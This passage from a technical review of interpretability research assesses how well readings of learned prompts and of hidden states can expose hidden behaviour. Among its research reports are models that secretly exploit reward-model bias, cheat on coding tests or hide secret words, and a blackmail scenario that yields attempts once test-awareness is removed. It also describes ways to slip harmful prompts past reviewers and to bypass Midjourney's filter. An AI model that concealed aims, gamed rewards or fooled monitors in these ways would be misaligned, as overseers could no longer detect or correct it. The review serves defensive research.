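An average of 83% is impressive for a model of this size that nobody had trained to describe its own vectors. But it slightly overstates how faithful the descriptions are, because overshooting on one behaviour offsets undershooting on another. Replies averaged 54 words with the learned word for short answers and 23 with its description. The description scored 110% for this, although a faithful one would have matched the 54. The average scores for the learned words and the descriptions differ by 9 points, but a typical description's score differs from its own word's by about 18.

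The wording of the questions probably matters a good deal. Hewitt and colleagues kept the phrase from training, "Give me a ___ answer", in every question, so that the word would have its usual effect. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* gives a reason to do so. A small Qwen model produced fragments of Hebrew and Greek when asked about its arithmetic prompts in isolation, but it often named the operation correctly when the question included a list of numbers in the training format. Even then, more effective prompts didn't reliably get better descriptions. The prompt for adding one-digit numbers produced the right answer 96% of the time, but the model misdescribed it more often than any other, as a prompt for continuing a sequence.

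Asking a model about a learned word can also produce made-up details. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trained a word to stand for a fictional tower in Montevideo. The model's answers stayed on the theme of a famous landmark, but it often invented names, dates and heights.

### The word for saying "like"

The worst long description was for the word that makes Gemma overuse "like". "Like" normally makes up 0.3% of the words in Gemma's answers. The learned word raised that to 9.3%, while the description raised it only to 3.1%.

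Gemma's synonyms for this word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", none of which had much effect. They may reflect the vector's starting point, because Hewitt and colleagues initialised it as a copy of the embedding of "single". Similarly, the word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. If the starting point does explain the synonyms, asking the model shares a weakness with projection, which also tends to return the developer's starting words.

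The questionnaire answers described the behaviour no better. Gemma wrote that such responses focus on individual elements and break ideas into small parts. None of the twelve published answers mentions the habit of using informal fillers such as "like", though most of them are full of it. Gemini's summary nevertheless included an instruction to use such fillers. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed the word in the answers rather than relying on anything Gemma reported about itself.

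Something similar may have happened with flattery. When asked three times to describe such responses, Gemma called them robotic and overly formal once, and witty and evasive twice. But its answers about tone mentioned warmth and admiration, and many of the answers lavishly complimented the user. Gemini's instruction to open with a compliment on the user's intelligence or curiosity closed 100% of the gap.

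So some of the 83% may come from a capable second model inferring the instruction from the behaviour. To measure how much, the researchers could, as a control, give Gemini twelve ordinary answers written under the learned word, with no questions about its meaning, and score the resulting instruction. If it scored as well, the self-descriptions would have contributed nothing.

A summary based on how the questionnaire answers look gives the reviewer a useful description of habits that appear in every answer, but it would leave out misbehaviour that occurs only under some condition.

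### "Lack"

In an informal trial, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the learned word for single-sentence answers. Gemma falsely replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "no", "lack", "absence" and seven more. They then gave Gemma ordinary questions followed by "Give me a lack answer". When the question was a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma named three ingredients and added "Repeat." The average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap to the training examples.

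The effect carried over to Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been given the learned vector. Its median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to a human reader but affect the model similarly.

Some of the drop might come from putting any unusual adjective in that position. Asking for an "accurate" answer cut Gemma's replies from 787 words to 597. But "record", another of Gemma's suggestions for the single-sentence word, left the number of sentences unchanged, so the position alone can't explain the effect of "lack". Researchers also picked "lack" because it was striking, and nobody has measured how common such words are.

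Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that models and people divide the world into different concepts. They warn that researchers who find something inside a model are too quick to give it a familiar human label. On that view, Gemma's meaning for "lack" only partly overlaps with the English one, and the same could be true of words that look sensible.

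A reviewer who saw an unknown prompt read as "give a lack answer" would probably guess that the prompt makes the model leave things out or refuse. Trying the word would show what it does, but the reading would then have added nothing. Patel and colleagues list scrutability, whether a person can understand the text, as a separate requirement from faithfulness, and "lack" is a good reason to separate the two. The plug-in test involves no human reader, so it can't detect that a reading would mislead one.

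A less conspicuous word could do more damage. Gemma's suggestions for the flattery word included "unrivaled", which closed 25% of the gap. Most people would take a request for an unrivaled answer as a request for quality.

### Choosing the reading by its score

A plug-in score that can check one reading can also pick the best of many. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, use it this way to find out what training data would teach a model. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls and had it write 10,000 number sequences for each animal. People can't tell from the numbers which animal was used, but a model trained on them may pick up the preference, an effect called subliminal learning.

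The SALVE method first trains a continuous prompt of 128 vectors on the sequences. It then asks the model to repeat its instructions, and builds the reading one sentence at a time. In each of twelve rounds, the model generates 64 continuations. SALVE replaces the trained prompt with each candidate text and keeps the four texts that help the model best predict a sample of 256 sequences.

Hu and colleagues compared the results with those of other methods that search for a text to fit the same data. An empty prompt gives a higher prediction loss than the instruction that produced the numbers, and the table's first column of figures shows the share of that gap each text closes, computed from Hu and colleagues' averages. The second column shows how often a model given the text names the animal as its favourite.

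| Text | Gap closed on the number sequences | Names the animal as favourite | Readings that mention the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0% | 4% | – |
| GBDA (direct search over tokens) | 63% | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| LARGO (self-description, no sentence search) | 65% | 38% | 7 of 20 |
| SALVE | 76% | 88% | 18 of 20 |
| True instruction | 100% | 98% | – |

SALVE's result is the best evidence so far that a plug-in score can lead to a correct reading. Eighteen of its twenty readings named a hidden preference that can't be found by inspecting the data. GBDA's texts are gibberish, yet they closed 63% of the gap on the inputs used for scoring, but they had almost none of the effect on questions about animals. A reviewer who saw only that score and SALVE's 76% would have little reason to expect the two sets of texts to behave so differently.

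Hu and colleagues also prove that a perfect score would settle the matter in their setting. If a text s* produced the data, the expected loss of any other text s is

loss(s) = H + average over inputs of KL( outputs under s* ‖ outputs under s )

H, the unpredictability of the outputs under s*, doesn't depend on s. The KL term is never negative and is zero only if s and s* give identical probabilities. Under mild conditions on the model's weights, two different texts never give identical probabilities, so only s* reaches the minimum.

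The proof is less useful for learned prompts in general, because there may be no text that produces the same outputs as an arbitrary list of vectors. It also applies only at the exact minimum, whereas SALVE's readings closed 76% of the gap. A text that close could still be wrong about the one phrase a reviewer cares about.

Hu and colleagues also biased the model without a typed instruction, by adding a vector to its hidden states as it wrote the numbers. In about a third of the runs, the search found a reading that named the animal but discarded it because a more generic text predicted the numbers better. This is a serious failure for a safety check, since the scoring removed the informative reading. A reviewer would do better to see all the candidates that scored reasonably well, including those the search discarded.

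### What passing shows

A pass shows that the text is sufficient to produce the measured behaviour on the tested inputs, but the text can still misrepresent the danger, as one description did in the work of Hewitt and colleagues. They made the training examples for wrong answers by asking a strong model for answers that were factually wrong or fatally flawed. Gemini described the learned word as an instruction to give one random word or a string of characters, and to avoid complete sentences. A judge model rated the answers produced with this description 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, against 7.8 for those produced with the learned word, hence the 127%. But nobody would be deceived by random characters, while a wrong answer in ordinary prose might well do harm.

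The result also depends on the request. On average, five of the learned words closed 101% of the gap when the request used the exact sentence from training, 75% across several wordings, and 52% when two of the words appeared in one request. Hewitt and colleagues don't report how well the descriptions work under the same changes, so a description that matches its word in one sentence might not match it in another.

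Passing the test also doesn't show that the text is complete. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tested learned vectors, and the instructions that the vision-language model had written from them, on a newer Qwen model. The vectors did better than the instructions on 18 of 20 data sets, so they evidently carried something useful that the instructions had left out.

A reading may be incomplete, and it may also include text unrelated to the behaviour. One of SALVE's readings, from data chosen to make a model agree with its users, contains an instruction to avoid saying anything negative about people, followed by a claim to be very judgmental about carbs. Deleting one sentence at a time and repeating the test would show which parts have an effect.

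The prompt and the text may also produce the same behaviour in different ways. Ju and colleagues' learned prompt was often misled by praise of food. A typed question about whether the reviewer liked the film might score the same on ordinary reviews without being misled in this way, so comparing those scores would not reveal the difference.

### The test as a partial safeguard

These results are encouraging for detecting behaviour that shows in every answer. The long descriptions of the flattery and wrong-answer words would have worried a reviewer, even though one of them got the details wrong. The plug-in test can also cut false alarms, because running an alarming reading of a harmless prompt will often show that the reading causes behaviour the prompt doesn't.

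Average scores are poorly suited to detecting rare effects. If a résumé prompt makes a model mistreat one applicant in a hundred, a reading that omits this can still agree with the prompt on 99% of applicants, and only a very large sample would reveal the difference. A reviewer could instead run the model with the prompt and with the reading on thousands of résumés, then examine those where the outputs differ most. The mistreated applicants should be near the top of that list, because the model would treat them fairly under the reading but not under the prompt. The reviewer wouldn't need labels or a guess about which detail matters, but the sample must include some affected applicants, and differences in format or style could push them down the list. Hewitt and colleagues compare only averages, and ranking individual differences seems worth testing.

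The test makes deception harder for a hostile prompt maker but doesn't prevent it. A wayward prompt paired with an unrelated text fails immediately. To pass, the maker has to supply a text that performs the prompt's main task, and the résumé company's harmless description does that. The description is accurate but incomplete, and a good score would make it look verified.

Hu and colleagues use a second test that would catch words like "lack". One model reads the recovered text and predicts five ways behaviour might change, and another judges whether any prediction matches the trait the researchers selected the data to produce. On data selected to produce excessive agreement or malice, some readings got full marks and others got zero. On randomly selected data, the scores were almost always near zero, which suggests few false alarms. A reading that passed both tests would cause the behaviour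 and also let a reader anticipate it.

The safest way to use a reading that passes is to discard the learned prompt and run the text in its place. Anything the reading missed then no longer matters, because the vectors that caused it are gone. A customer of the résumé company could run "rank the applicants by merit" instead of the learned prompt, which would remove the hidden discrimination but not any bias in the model itself. People have to be able to understand the text, or the problem of "lack" remains. The text also has to work well enough to be worth using. For simple habits such as brevity or flattery, a description can do nearly everything the vectors did. But the instructions from Kongsomjit and colleagues' translator kept only 32% of the learned prompts' performance on average, a loss few customers would accept.

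## Training prompts to be readable

A developer who would rather run text than vectors could train the prompt as text from the start, so that it needs no translation. One way is to restrict the prompt to the embeddings of real tokens, so that projection loses nothing. Another is to penalise text that doesn't sound like natural language. A developer can also do both at once.

### Keeping the prompt on real tokens

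Training moves a prompt's vectors in small steps, but no two token embeddings are that close together. If a developer replaced each vector with the nearest token's embedding after every step, small steps would have no effect, because each vector would return to the token it started from.

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, get around this with a method called PEZ. It keeps a continuous prompt P in the background and repeats three operations:

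P′ = projection of P
g = gradient of the task loss at P′
P ← P − α × g

Backpropagation computes the gradient, and α sets the step size. The model processes only the real tokens in P′, while the adjustments build up in P. After the last step, the developer keeps the projection and discards the continuous prompt.

Suppose embeddings had one number, with "dull" at 0 and "awful" at 1, and each step moved the vector 0.2 toward "awful". A method that snaps the vector to the nearest token after every step would stay at "dull" forever. Under PEZ, the background vector reaches 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where its nearest token becomes "awful".

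Wen and colleagues used PEZ to train prompts of ten real tokens for GPT-2 Large. The prompts scored 88.1% on SST-2 and 77.1% on AGNews, while learned prompts that were not restricted to real tokens scored 93.4% and 92.8%. With only a fixed template such as "It was", the model scored 80.8% and 58.3%. On both tasks, the real-token prompts achieved a little over half of the unrestricted prompts' gain over the template.

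The resulting prompts aren't sentences. One SST-2 prompt contains "negative", "immature", "energetic" and "screenplay" among fragments such as "ollywood". A reader could tell that it concerns judging films. Wen and colleagues started training from the label words, but every token moved away from its starting value, and "negative" reappeared during training.

### A penalty for unnatural text

The usual measure of how natural a text sounds is its perplexity, which depends on how well a language model predicts each token from the ones before it:

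perplexity = exp( average over the tokens of −log( probability of the token, given the earlier tokens ) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Lower values mean more predictable text. Patel and colleagues add this to the task loss, with GPT2-XL as the model that judges the text:

J(P) = task loss of P + λ × perplexity of the projection of P

The weight λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for more natural text.

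They meant to use this objective with PEZ but first tested PEZ without the penalty, on the yes/no questions of BoolQ. They used T5-small, a model with about 60 million weights. The best learned prompt reached 62% accuracy. PEZ reached 38%, the same as no prompt, so they concluded that it had failed to converge and never ran it with the penalty.

This comparison probably provides no evidence about readability. With only two possible answers, the accuracies of always answering "yes" and always answering "no" add up to 100%, as 62 and 38 do. The learned prompt may only have switched the model from one constant answer to the other. Patel and colleagues don't report the individual answers, but the projections of their 100-vector prompts contain "yes" dozens of times and "no" only a few times.

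Patel and colleagues applied the perplexity penalty to RLPrompt, which finds text prompts by reinforcement learning. In RLPrompt, a small trainable network on top of a frozen language model proposes the tokens, and training rewards proposals that make the target model more accurate. Patel and colleagues changed the reward to also favour low perplexity. The target model was DistilGPT2, with about 82 million weights, and the task was SST-2.

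| Tokens in prompt | Weight on perplexity | Accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.81 | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.71 | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| 5 | perplexity only | 0.50 | Site Style Set Style : |
| 15 | 0 | 0.78 | Platform Offline Remote Student Station … |
| 15 | 0.01 | 0.69 | "Site", "Manager" and "State", each several times |
| 15 | perplexity only | 0.50 | "Options", then "Info" over and over |

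The penalty cost about ten points of accuracy, and the text was no easier to understand. None of the examples mentions films or opinions.

One would expect a penalty on perplexity to produce this repetition. Suppose GPT2-XL assigns the first "Info" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and each of the fourteen repeats a probability of one half. The string's perplexity is then about 3.5, far lower than that of most ordinary sentences. A search that minimises perplexity will find such strings before it finds a clear instruction.

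### How fundamental is the trade-off?

Patel and colleagues conclude that there is "a fundamental trade-off" between interpretability and task performance. This has to be true in a weak sense, because readable prompts are a subset of all lists of vectors, so the best readable prompt can't outperform the best prompt overall. A developer needs to know how much performance is lost, and the experiments provide little evidence about that.

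The SST-2 table shows a trade-off between accuracy and perplexity, but for each prompt length it has only two rows in which accuracy counted, and the readable end of the trade-off is missing. Patel and colleagues say that perplexity may be a flawed stand-in for what a person can understand.

Their other experiment with RLPrompt, which rewrote Yelp reviews in a different style, went better. The penalty made the prompts much more predictable and lowered the content score by only about 10%. Some of the words became recognisable, though the prompts still didn't read as instructions. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, a fluency penalty changed accuracy by about 0.1 points on each of three tasks, but the penalty's weight was tiny and the text stayed incoherent.

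Model size probably matters more than any of this. DistilGPT2, like the GPT-2 models in the waywardness experiments, was never trained to follow instructions. In a model trained to follow them, readable prompts can be among the effective ones, and the loss might be small.

There is some recent evidence for this. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, search for a question that would lead a model to give a particular answer. They argue that searches return nonsense because the problem has too many solutions. A great many token strings make the answer likely, and hardly any of them are sentences. So they minimise

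−log P(answer | question) − log P(question)

where the second term is the number of tokens times the logarithm of the perplexity. It is a fluency penalty again, but probability theory fixes its weight.

They also change how the search works. A separately trained model, which generates text backwards from the answer, writes a fluent starting question. The search then proposes replacing, inserting or deleting one or two tokens at a time, and accepts or rejects each change at random, with probabilities that favour good questions. On 371 question-and-answer pairs with a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, this produced more natural questions than PEZ or a standard greedy search. The model's confidence in the right answer was only slightly lower with these questions than with the real ones.

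When Nando Tezoh and colleagues added the same fluency term to the greedy search, it still gave less natural text, so some of the apparent trade-off comes from poor searching. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the rival methods started from random tokens. Finding one question for one answer is also much easier than finding an instruction that works on thousands of inputs. Still, a different search reduces the trade-off so much that it is hard to call it fundamental.

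### Fluent text about something else

A joint objective can also succeed on its own terms and produce a misleading text. Khashabi and colleagues consider a search that maximises

P(task data | p) × P(projection of p)

where the first factor measures how well the prompt does the task and the second how natural its projection sounds. Their wayward prompts do well on both, though the text they project to has nothing to do with the task.

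The loophole exists because one factor evaluates the vectors and the other evaluates their nearest words. PEZ closes it by computing the task loss at the projected tokens, so the loss measures how well the words themselves work as a prompt. Khashabi and colleagues warn that searching over word probabilities doesn't help, since a blend of several words is still a point between embeddings. This is true of blends, but a method that commits to one token per position leaves no room for a hidden vector.

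Even then, the objective doesn't measure whether the text is about the task. For example, if λ = 0.01, a true description of the task with a loss of 0.40 and a perplexity of 30 has a total of 0.70. The opening of an unrelated story with a loss of 0.45 and a perplexity of 15 has a total of 0.60, so the search returns the story.

This matters only if unrelated text can steer a model well, and it seems it can. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write system prompts about tone, ritual or persona, and rejected any that contained a word from a list of task-related terms. They tested 24 candidates on training questions, had the model rewrite the best five into 24 new ones, and repeated this for three rounds. On Qwen3.5-27B, the winning prompts averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 68.0% for PromptWizard,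 which writes prompts specifically for each task.

A single prompt shared by all seven benchmarks averaged 73.3% on the same model, so these prompts probably changed how the model answers in general, such as how carefully it works. The model can already get the task from the benchmark question. A list of forbidden words also can't exclude every hint. For example, a prompt about a slow ritual might encourage step-by-step work.

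Batorski and colleagues also ran experiments that are more worrying for a safety check. They searched for prompts that make a model choose wrong answers or always pick the first option, and the resulting texts usually produced this behaviour more reliably than a direct command did. The texts drew on themes such as misdirection and being first, which might give a suspicious reader a hint, but they didn't ask for the behaviour. A reviewer could read every word of such a prompt, with no projection or translation involved, and still approve it.

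### Nonsense that works

Other searches produce unreadable text made entirely of real tokens. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took ordinary requests, collected 100 of a model's responses to each, and searched for a token string that made those responses as likely as possible. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 to guess the request from the same responses. They scored each text by the KL divergence between the model's outputs for that text and its outputs for the original request, so lower is better.

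For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4's suggestion, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", scored 16.3, while a string ending in "cation of stars efect" scored 4.4. Searches that started from GPT-4's suggestions produced garbled strings that beat those suggestions for about 92 of 100 requests.

Most people would still say that GPT-4's question describes the request better. The divergence counts every difference in the model's wording, and the model may word its reply to a question differently from its reply to a command. These strings, like the learned word whose synonym was "lack", show that a text can closely match a prompt's effect while telling a person little.

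Melamed and colleagues tried to make the strings more readable. Adding a fluency penalty to the search produced text with fewer strange tokens, but in 70% of comparisons this text matched the original less well than text found without the penalty. Removing about 15,000 tokens that didn't appear in a collection of English text made no significant difference, so a string of English fragments can evidently match the original as well as one with exotic characters.

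Garbled text can also carry detailed information. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for scrambled versions of short passages that two 7-billion-weight models could translate back into English. They then gave other models the scrambled passages with questions in plain English. GPT-4o answered 88% correctly, compared with 98% for the original passages and 61% for passages with shuffled words and some added noise. On simple mathematics problems, the corresponding scores were 53%, 95% and 25%.

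A reviewer could therefore ask a model to translate a garbled prompt. This would probably help with strings like these, since Duan and colleagues selected them for being translatable. But the translation would be a model-generated description, and the reviewer would again have to check whether it was faithful.

### Rerunning, editing and moving a text

Anyone can experiment with a prompt made of tokens, which is still a practical advantage over a list of vectors. Wen and colleagues point out that text works through an ordinary API, where users can't supply their own vectors, and can be reused on models with a different embedding space.

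Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, used simple edits to examine how 208 nonsensical ten-token prompts each make Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation. By deleting tokens one at a time, they shortened 73% of the prompts without changing the output. The last token mattered most and often led naturally into the continuation. Many of the others were fillers that unrelated tokens could replace. In one prompt, changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" changed the output from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada.

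The four researchers could also pick out the influential tokens by eye. Tokens they marked as important had a median of 2 substitutes that left the output unchanged, compared with 15 for the rest. But they could see the output when they made these judgements, whereas a safety reviewer wants to predict it. Melamed and colleagues also found that replacing single tokens with an "unknown" marker usually disturbed their garbled prompts more than ordinary ones, so a reviewer would need to test the prompt without a strange token before dismissing that token.

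Trying a text on another model is also a useful test, but a harmless result there is only weak evidence that the prompt is safe. Of 100 garbled prompts that Melamed and colleagues trained on Vicuna, 62 got the top rating for faithful responses on GPT-4, but only 36 did on Claude 3 Haiku. A harmful prompt might work on the customer's model and do nothing on the reviewer's.

Automatic text filters are easy to add but fairly easy to get around. Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find a prompt that made the image generator Midjourney reproduce a picture it had blocked, without using the banned word. Melamed and colleagues suggest rejecting text with high perplexity, which should catch most garbled prompts but not fluent ones about rituals. They also suggest paraphrasing the prompt before use, which looks more promising. A paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the tokens, so an effect that depended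 on the exact wording should weaken or disappear.

The résumé company's customers would therefore be better off insisting on a text prompt, even if it made the model somewhat less accurate. The company could no longer hide the discrimination in vectors near harmless words, and would have to find a sentence that reads as fair but still makes the model mistreat one group. Batorski and colleagues' searches suggest that this may be possible for behavior that appears in every answer, but they didn't look for text that changes the model's behavior only in rare cases.

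## Other ways of reading a model's internal vectors

Text prompts often perform worse than vectors, so some suppliers will keep selling vectors. Projection and the translator from Kongsomjit and colleagues both read those vectors before the model has processed them. Most researchers who study the inside of language models read hidden states, which a model computes while it runs. Their methods should also work on a model running under a learned prompt, though they have mostly used them for other purposes.

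A reviewer could read the hidden states at the prompt's positions, which in left-to-right models are the same for every input. The reviewer could also read the states at later positions, where the model processes the user's text and writes its answer, but these depend on the input, so reading them covers only inputs that someone has tried.

| Method | Input | Output | Training | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
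| Projection of a learned prompt | One prompt vector | Nearest token | None | Use the tokens as the prompt |
| Logit lens | One hidden state | Ranked tokens | None | Compare with the model's answer |
| Tuned lens | One hidden state | Ranked tokens | A linear map per layer | Compare with the model's final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | One hidden state | Ranked tokens | None, but an average over 1,000 texts | Swap one concept for another and see if the answer changes |
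| Probe | One hidden state | Score for one named property | Labelled examples | New labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | One hidden state | A few active features, which still need labels | A large collection of hidden states | Rebuild the hidden state; change a feature |
| Activation explainer | Hidden states and a question | An answer in sentences | Questions with known answers | New questions with known answers |

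### Projecting hidden states onto the vocabulary

A model scores possible next tokens by multiplying its last hidden state by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix W. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a hidden state h from an earlier layer:

scores = W · norm(h)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The method needs no training. It works best on late layers, because each layer adds to a running total and a late hidden state is already close to its final form. Earlier layers represent things differently, and the words the method produces from them make less sense.

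The tuned lens is meant to correct for this with a linear map for each layer, trained so that its output matches the model's final prediction. But in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that it tends to show the answer early and miss the steps in between. This is to be expected, since the training rewards a map only for predicting the answer, not for showing how the model got there.

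Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, propose a different correction, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in the final hidden state changes when each number in h changes slightly. If hidden states had only one number, and raising h by 0.1 raised the final state by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another, the Jacobians would be 3 and 1, with an average of 2. The lens uses an average over many positions in 1,000 texts:

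J = average of ∂(final hidden state) / ∂h
scores = W · norm(J h)

The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the hidden state h unchanged. Averaging across texts is meant to pick out words that a hidden state generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, and to filter out effects specific to one text.

To test whether the words were faithful, Gurnee and colleagues changed the hidden states. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8". In the middle layers, "spider" ranked high in the lens, although it appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the components of the hidden states along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "6". Across 50 similar questions, the swap produced the answer that matched the swapped-in word in 70% of trials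 on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers. If the direction for "spider" had simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. A successful swap shows that the named concept was part of how the model reached its answer, while the plug-in test for learned prompts shows only that a text can produce a behaviour.

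### Words that matter and words that don't

Signs of hidden aims also showed up in the lens's output. Researchers had trained one model to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to keep this secret. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the trained model's replies, even to unrelated questions such as an arithmetic problem. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, or when the researchers used the logit lens on the misaligned model. The lens result is close to what a reviewer of learned prompts needs, because the inputs gave the model no occasion to misbehave. However, the researchers already knew which two words to look for.

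In another model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared at the start of replies to ordinary coding requests. Many of these words also appeared in an earlier version, whose training had included documents about such cheating but no practice at it. The words might therefore reflect a subject in the model's training data as much as what the model was going to do.

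A third experiment used a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" ranked high in the lens's output while the model processed the scenario. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. So the lens had picked out directions that affected the model's behaviour, and a tester reading only the model's original answers would have seen no sign of the 13 attempts.

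But a word can rank high without affecting the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" ranked high whatever the model was asked to do. When it was asked to name an author, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When it only had to continue the passage, the same replacement had no effect, and the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

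The lens can also miss information that the model is using. Given a text with lines of about equal length, the model broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers made no difference. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how long the lines were. The researchers suggest that the lens shows information the model is reasoning with flexibly and often misses what it does automatically, and they warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might not show up either. A learned résumé prompt that makes the model mark down certain applicants might work just as automatically, without any word that reveals it appearing in any layer.

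The lens has one direction per token, so a concept without a one-token name may show up only in pieces or not at all. In roughly the first third of the layers, the words it produces are mostly noise. Even in the middle layers, the directions active at any one time account for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states. Most of the published results are on Anthropic's models, although a Hugging Face post, *J-Space*, tries to reproduce a small example on an open model.

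### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in a hidden state. The simplest kind computes

probability of the property = sigmoid( w · h + b )

and learns w and b from examples that people have labelled. For learned prompts, a reviewer would need many prompts known to be biased or fair. The probe would then give a new prompt a score for bias, but nothing else. A customer of the résumé company who had thought of training such a probe would already suspect the problem.

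Researchers check a probe on new labelled examples. A high score shows that the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not use it. Gurnee and colleagues measured this difference on 90 questions with an unspoken middle step, like the spider question. They built a simple probe direction for each middle step by averaging hidden states from texts that implied it. They then split each direction into a part made of the lens's word directions, which held 10% to 15% of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping the word-direction part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers kept the word directions fixed. A probe could therefore be accurate while relying mostly on parts of the hidden state that have little effect on the answer.

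A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a named property. It learns a large dictionary of directions d, called features, and rewrites each hidden state as a sum in which nearly all the weights are zero:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Ju and colleagues' word mixtures have the same form, but their directions were word embeddings. An autoencoder learns its directions from the hidden states, so a feature can represent something no single word names, or a grammatical detail that a word-based lens would miss.

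The features come without names, so a person or, often, another language model labels each one based on the texts that activate it most strongly. The label is an interpretation and can be wrong. If the top examples for a feature were all complaints from tenants, the feature could stand for complaints, housing or formal letters. A researcher can test the label by strengthening or removing the feature and observing how the model's output changes.

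An autoencoder has one advantage over projection, which returns a word even when the match is poor. The autoencoder's reconstruction error, the distance between h and the rebuilt version, is large when its features don't fit h. Learned prompts may produce hidden states unlike any from ordinary text, and a reviewer who saw a large error would at least know not to rely on the labels.

### Models that answer questions about hidden states

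An activation explainer is a language model trained to take in hidden states and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained general-purpose explainers in *Activation Oracles*. Their procedure resembles InSPEcT, except that they train the explaining model.

1. Run the target model on a text and save one or more hidden states v from a middle layer.
2. Give the explainer a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", preceded by one placeholder per saved vector.
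3. Early in the explainer's run, add each saved vector to the hidden state h of its placeholder: h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|
4. Let the explainer write its answer.

Dividing by |v| discards the vector's length, so the explainer gets only its direction. Training used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions about a text, and guesses at the words before or after the saved positions. Training took 10 hours on an H100 processor for an 8-billion-weight Qwen model.

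Karvonen and colleagues tested the explainers on models with secrets. Twenty versions of Google's Gemma each hinted at a secret word but had learned never to say it. The explainer named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In a test closer to learned prompts, a Llama model followed extra instructions encoded in its prompt and had learned not to reveal them. The explainer got 59% of these right, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. On two of the three kinds of secret tested, the explainer also did at least as well as the best text-only method, which was to have the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is…".

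In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues ran the same text through a model before and after fine-tuning, subtracted one set of hidden states from the other, and asked the explainer about the difference. A reviewer could do the same with and without a learned prompt, which would remove much of what comes from the user's text. The explainer could answer questions about such differences without being trained on them, but its average score was only 2 out of 5. A 2 means that its answers gave the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, but didn't mention that something was wrong with the model. Most of these models behaved normally outside their subject, so there may have been little more to find. But an answer that only gave the subject of a résumé prompt wouldn't help the customer, who would already know it.

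The explainers also weren't trained to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues report that the explainers often answer when their confidence is low.

### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

An explainer can give a correct answer that depends little on the target model's own processing. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions that earlier work had used to evaluate explainers, such as which currency a country uses. It compared a trained explainer, which received Llama's hidden states, with an ordinary copy of Llama that received only the original text. Both averaged 64%. With Mistral's Ministral model, the text-only copy averaged 68% and the explainer 61%. Patchscopes scored 38% and 27% on the two models.

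The explainer may be recovering the input text from the hidden states and then answering from general knowledge. To test whether this could work, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text and had Llama answer from the reconstruction alone. On most question sets, Llama did about as well as the trained explainer.

They then trained only the target model on biographies of invented people with invented favourite foods, sports and countries. Neither Patchscopes nor the trained explainer got a single answer right. In the reverse test, only the explainer had learned about the invented people. The target's hidden states could contain a person's name but none of the facts, so a faithful explainer should have scored zero. It gave the answers from its own training between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question.

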